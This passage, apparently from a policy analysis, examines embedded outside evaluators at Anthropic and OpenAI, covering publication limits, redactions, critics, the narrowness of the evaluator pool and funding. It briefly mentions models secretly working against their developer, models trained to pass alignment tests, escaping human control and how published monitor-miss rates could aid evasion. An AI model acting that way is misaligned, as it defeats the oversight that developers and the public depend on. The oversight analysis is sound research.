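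| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The bottom row may be the most useful to readers, because it stops a company from quietly removing the evidence. But an evaluator who writes "redactions affected our conclusions" still can't say how.

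Both OpenAI pilots in the table have further limits on publication. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. This is a serious gap, since a main argument for embedding evaluators was that the worst problems may arise in models the public never sees. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's board will learn more than the public.

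Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also makes some kinds of evidence much harder to use. An engineer who hears that a monitor was switched off can check the logs, but a sociologist who hears from ten people that staff are afraid to delay a launch may have no log to check and would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself.

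OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, and none of them allows OpenAI to reject someone for being critical. In practice, though, a company with this right could interpret "confidentiality" broadly enough to reject someone who has often talked to journalists.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee, which Transluce calls independent, is better placed than a project manager to overrule OpenAI's staff, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the final appeal stays within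 the OpenAI organisation.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to the "employee-like" access that Altman pledged in September. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google and Meta both let METR assess their internal models in early 2026, and METR also lists Amazon as a past partner in piloting risk assessments. Its list doesn't include Microsoft or xAI.

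Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord, but Microsoft did not. The Accord requires companies to hire an auditor, which is a weaker commitment than the September pledges because an auditor can review a company's paperwork for a week and leave.

### What the critics object to

In a post published days after Amodei's essay, Gyges argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few people, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and seems right about authority. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. METR's November reports are some evidence against the claim that it would be too friendly, since it publicized the redactions prominently and questioned whether the models had crossed the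 warning threshold. But the reports don't show what would happen if METR found something that could stop a product launch.

Staff numbers are also a fair concern. Six people, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, can study one question well. Many more would be needed for the work Amodei described, which includes checking every safety commitment of a large company, watching its training and reporting incidents.

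Mowshowitz is more positive. He considers the four organisations at OpenAI credible and notes that the company invited them voluntarily. He objects that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise, which looks to him like a retreat. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. These researchers would know what evaluators need to see, but having left the company, they may also judge it harshly.

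Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there isn't yet a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. AI evaluators have to exercise judgement because they lack agreed rules like those accountants use to check a company's books. If the evidence is secret, nobody else can learn from that judgement or correct it. Cotra therefore wants companies to make the evidence public, so that researchers can work out standards together.

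Her argument for openness fits METR's November report well. Two groups of experts looked at the same evidence and were unsure what it meant, and the rest of the field couldn't see it. But a company can't publish a method for making a dangerous virus so that other researchers can debate it. The case for publishing is stronger for facts such as how often a monitor missed bad behaviour, although even those can help someone who wants to evade the monitor.

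Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, spoke at a conference on the day Anthropic announced METR's access. According to EconoTimes, she said evaluators also need expertise suited to the system they are assessing, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Evaluators of an agent also need to consider the software around the model, since good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. METR's and Apollo's results will be hard to compare in any case, because the two groups are answering different questions at different companies.

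### Whether the pilots widened the range of evaluators

The table covers the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen by early December, so it leaves out Hugging Face, which was still in talks. It classifies organisations by their main work, so it can't show whether METR also sent someone with a degree in economics.

| Organisation | Where | Main expertise | Risk or problem |
|---|---|---|---|
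| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | AI research | Rapid AI progress, misaligned behaviour, weak monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | AI research | Models secretly working against their developer |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Interpretability | Problems that arise in training |
| Transluce | OpenAI | AI research | Weak tests for deception and manipulation |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biosecurity | Presumably biological misuse |
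| Accenture | Anthropic | Consulting and applied AI | Misaligned behaviour and weak safeguards |

Four of the six are AI research organisations, and only those four are at OpenAI. All six are based in the United States or Europe. Most were already established evaluators. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio appear in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 list of outside testers, as does Faculty AI, which is apparently the Accenture business that leads the work at Anthropic. METR's former parent and Apollo were also among the six evaluators that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2023. The two newcomers, Goodfire and Transluce, are both AI research organisations in San Francisco.

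The pilots gave established evaluators much better access but did little to bring in new kinds of people. SecureBio and Accenture are partial exceptions. SecureBio brings knowledge of biology, and Accenture's consultants may know how a bank or hospital uses Claude in practice, which few AI researchers do. It isn't clear how much of that knowledge will reach the evaluation, because Faculty's AI specialists lead the project.

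The range of risks is also narrow. Manipulation is the only subject on the list that is obviously within psychology. Nobody is there to study discrimination, users in a mental health crisis, or the working conditions of data labellers. Concentrated power is also missing, as it has been from every count since 2023. METR's question comes close to it, because a company could become very powerful if AI lets it pull far ahead of its rivals. But METR studied whether the acceleration was happening and how risky the models were, not who would benefit.

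Choosing an organisation that works with people from varied backgrounds doesn't guarantee that they will take part in an evaluation. Clinicians helped shape Transluce's mental health evaluation, but OpenAI assigned Transluce to check alignment tests. Transluce could still ask a psychologist whether the manipulation tests resemble the ways people manipulate each other. However, anyone who works inside OpenAI needs the company's approval, and an outside adviser would probably not be allowed to see the unpublished tests.

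The evaluators' interests vary more than their backgrounds, though not always in a helpful way. Accenture makes money by helping clients use AI, including Claude, so a damning report could hurt its business. If its talks with Anthropic succeed, Hugging Face would bring a more useful set of interests. It hosts many models that compete with Claude, and it has been the victim of a failure, when another developer's agents broke into its systems. It might exaggerate a rival product's faults, but METR or SecureBio could check its claims.

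### A few trusted teams or broader access

Some people think that only a few technical teams should get access this deep, and their case is strong for the questions OpenAI asked. Finding out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its developer requires reading training records and running experiments, which most clinicians or lawyers couldn't do. Each additional person with access to the source code also increases the risk of a leak. Anthropic's requirements include expertise in assessing the capabilities of frontier models, including an understanding of how such tests go wrong, and METR is an obvious choice on that criterion.

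But the companies also want embedded evaluators to do work outside machine learning. Anthropic expects them to follow the decisions behind a model's development, talk to employees, check whether the company keeps its promises and look for its blind spots. Accident investigators, financial auditors and sociologists of organisations do this kind of work for a living. METR's 15 interviews at Anthropic were a form of social research. An experienced interviewer might have learned more from the same people and known which of them would be afraid to speak.

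An organisational researcher wouldn't need to see a company's most dangerous secrets. The company could let her interview staff and read the minutes of launch meetings without giving her source code or a version of the model that explains how to make weapons. A METR engineer could check the technical claims she hears.

Other kinds of evaluation don't require anyone to work inside the company. A clinician who wants to know how Claude answers a suicidal teenager needs time, a budget for queries and protection from an account ban. She would gain little from working in the company's office. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of transparency and oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers. People who favour a few trusted teams can also accept outside testing of this kind, since a test through the ordinary app puts no company secrets at risk.

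A company that embeds evaluators may neglect access for independent researchers. A developer with METR in its offices can truthfully say it has given outsiders unprecedented access, and a charity's request to test the app may then seem less urgent. Embedded teams also take up staff time that the company might otherwise spend answering other researchers. Companies could avoid this by announcing both kinds of access together, for example by matching each new embedded team with a number of protected accounts for independent researchers. Protected accounts cost far less than an embedded team, and OpenAI's usage policies currently ban most of what those researchers would want to do.

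Apollo Research warned before the pilots began that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies don't let the findings affect their decisions. The last condition also limits what evaluators from more varied backgrounds could achieve, because a company that wouldn't delay a launch over METR's findings is unlikely to delay one over a sociologist's.

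### Who should pay

METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use of their models, and OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing, devices and temporary office space. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly.

Refusing payment protects an evaluator's independence, but only organisations with another source of income can afford it. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, METR's 1,100 hours would be worth about $110,000. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 4,100 hours, worth roughly $410,000. A nonprofit with wealthy donors can cover these costs, but a rule against payment from developers would exclude a patients' group or a university department in Nairobi unless somebody else paid.

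Free tokens also have some value. METR says it uses the access and tokens that companies provide for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. An evaluator that came to rely on them would suffer if an offended developer withdrew them. The tokens are probably worth little compared with METR's donations, and METR receives them from several companies, so no single company has much leverage over it.

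Anthropic agrees that its arrangement with Accenture isn't ideal. Stanciuc reported that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, and is paying directly because neither exists yet. Anthropic has a point, since waiting for a perfect system would have meant no evaluation in the meantime. But it could have put part of the money into a fund run by someone else. Its share is $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, which is enough to pay 1,000 people full time at $100 an hour. Just 1% of that, $2 million a year, would pay for ten full-time evaluators from fields that neither company has included so far. This comparison is rough, because some of the money will no doubt go on computing and training rather than wages.

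In a pooled fund, several developers contribute money and a separate body decides which evaluators receive it. A developer that disliked one evaluator's report couldn't cut that evaluator's income without leaving the fund. If contributions are voluntary, the largest contributor could threaten to leave, and the fund might avoid upsetting it. Requiring developers by law to contribute would remove that threat.

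Government money would do the same, and taxpayers have a more direct interest in finding problems than developers do. But a government that funds evaluators can have the same conflicts of interest as one that runs its own institute, and it may prefer evaluators from its own country. Grants from several governments would reduce both risks, though small organisations would struggle with the paperwork.

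Neither funding source would automatically bring in new kinds of evaluators. The outside evaluations in developers' system cards already draw on a small set of funders, and a pooled fund whose board came from the same circles would probably support the same organisations. To attract a wider range of evaluators, a fund could reserve some of its money for each of several risks, including those that no embedded team now covers, and pay for the months a newcomer needs to learn how to test a model. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to finish a proposal by 15 December on what governments could do for embedded evaluators, including on funding.
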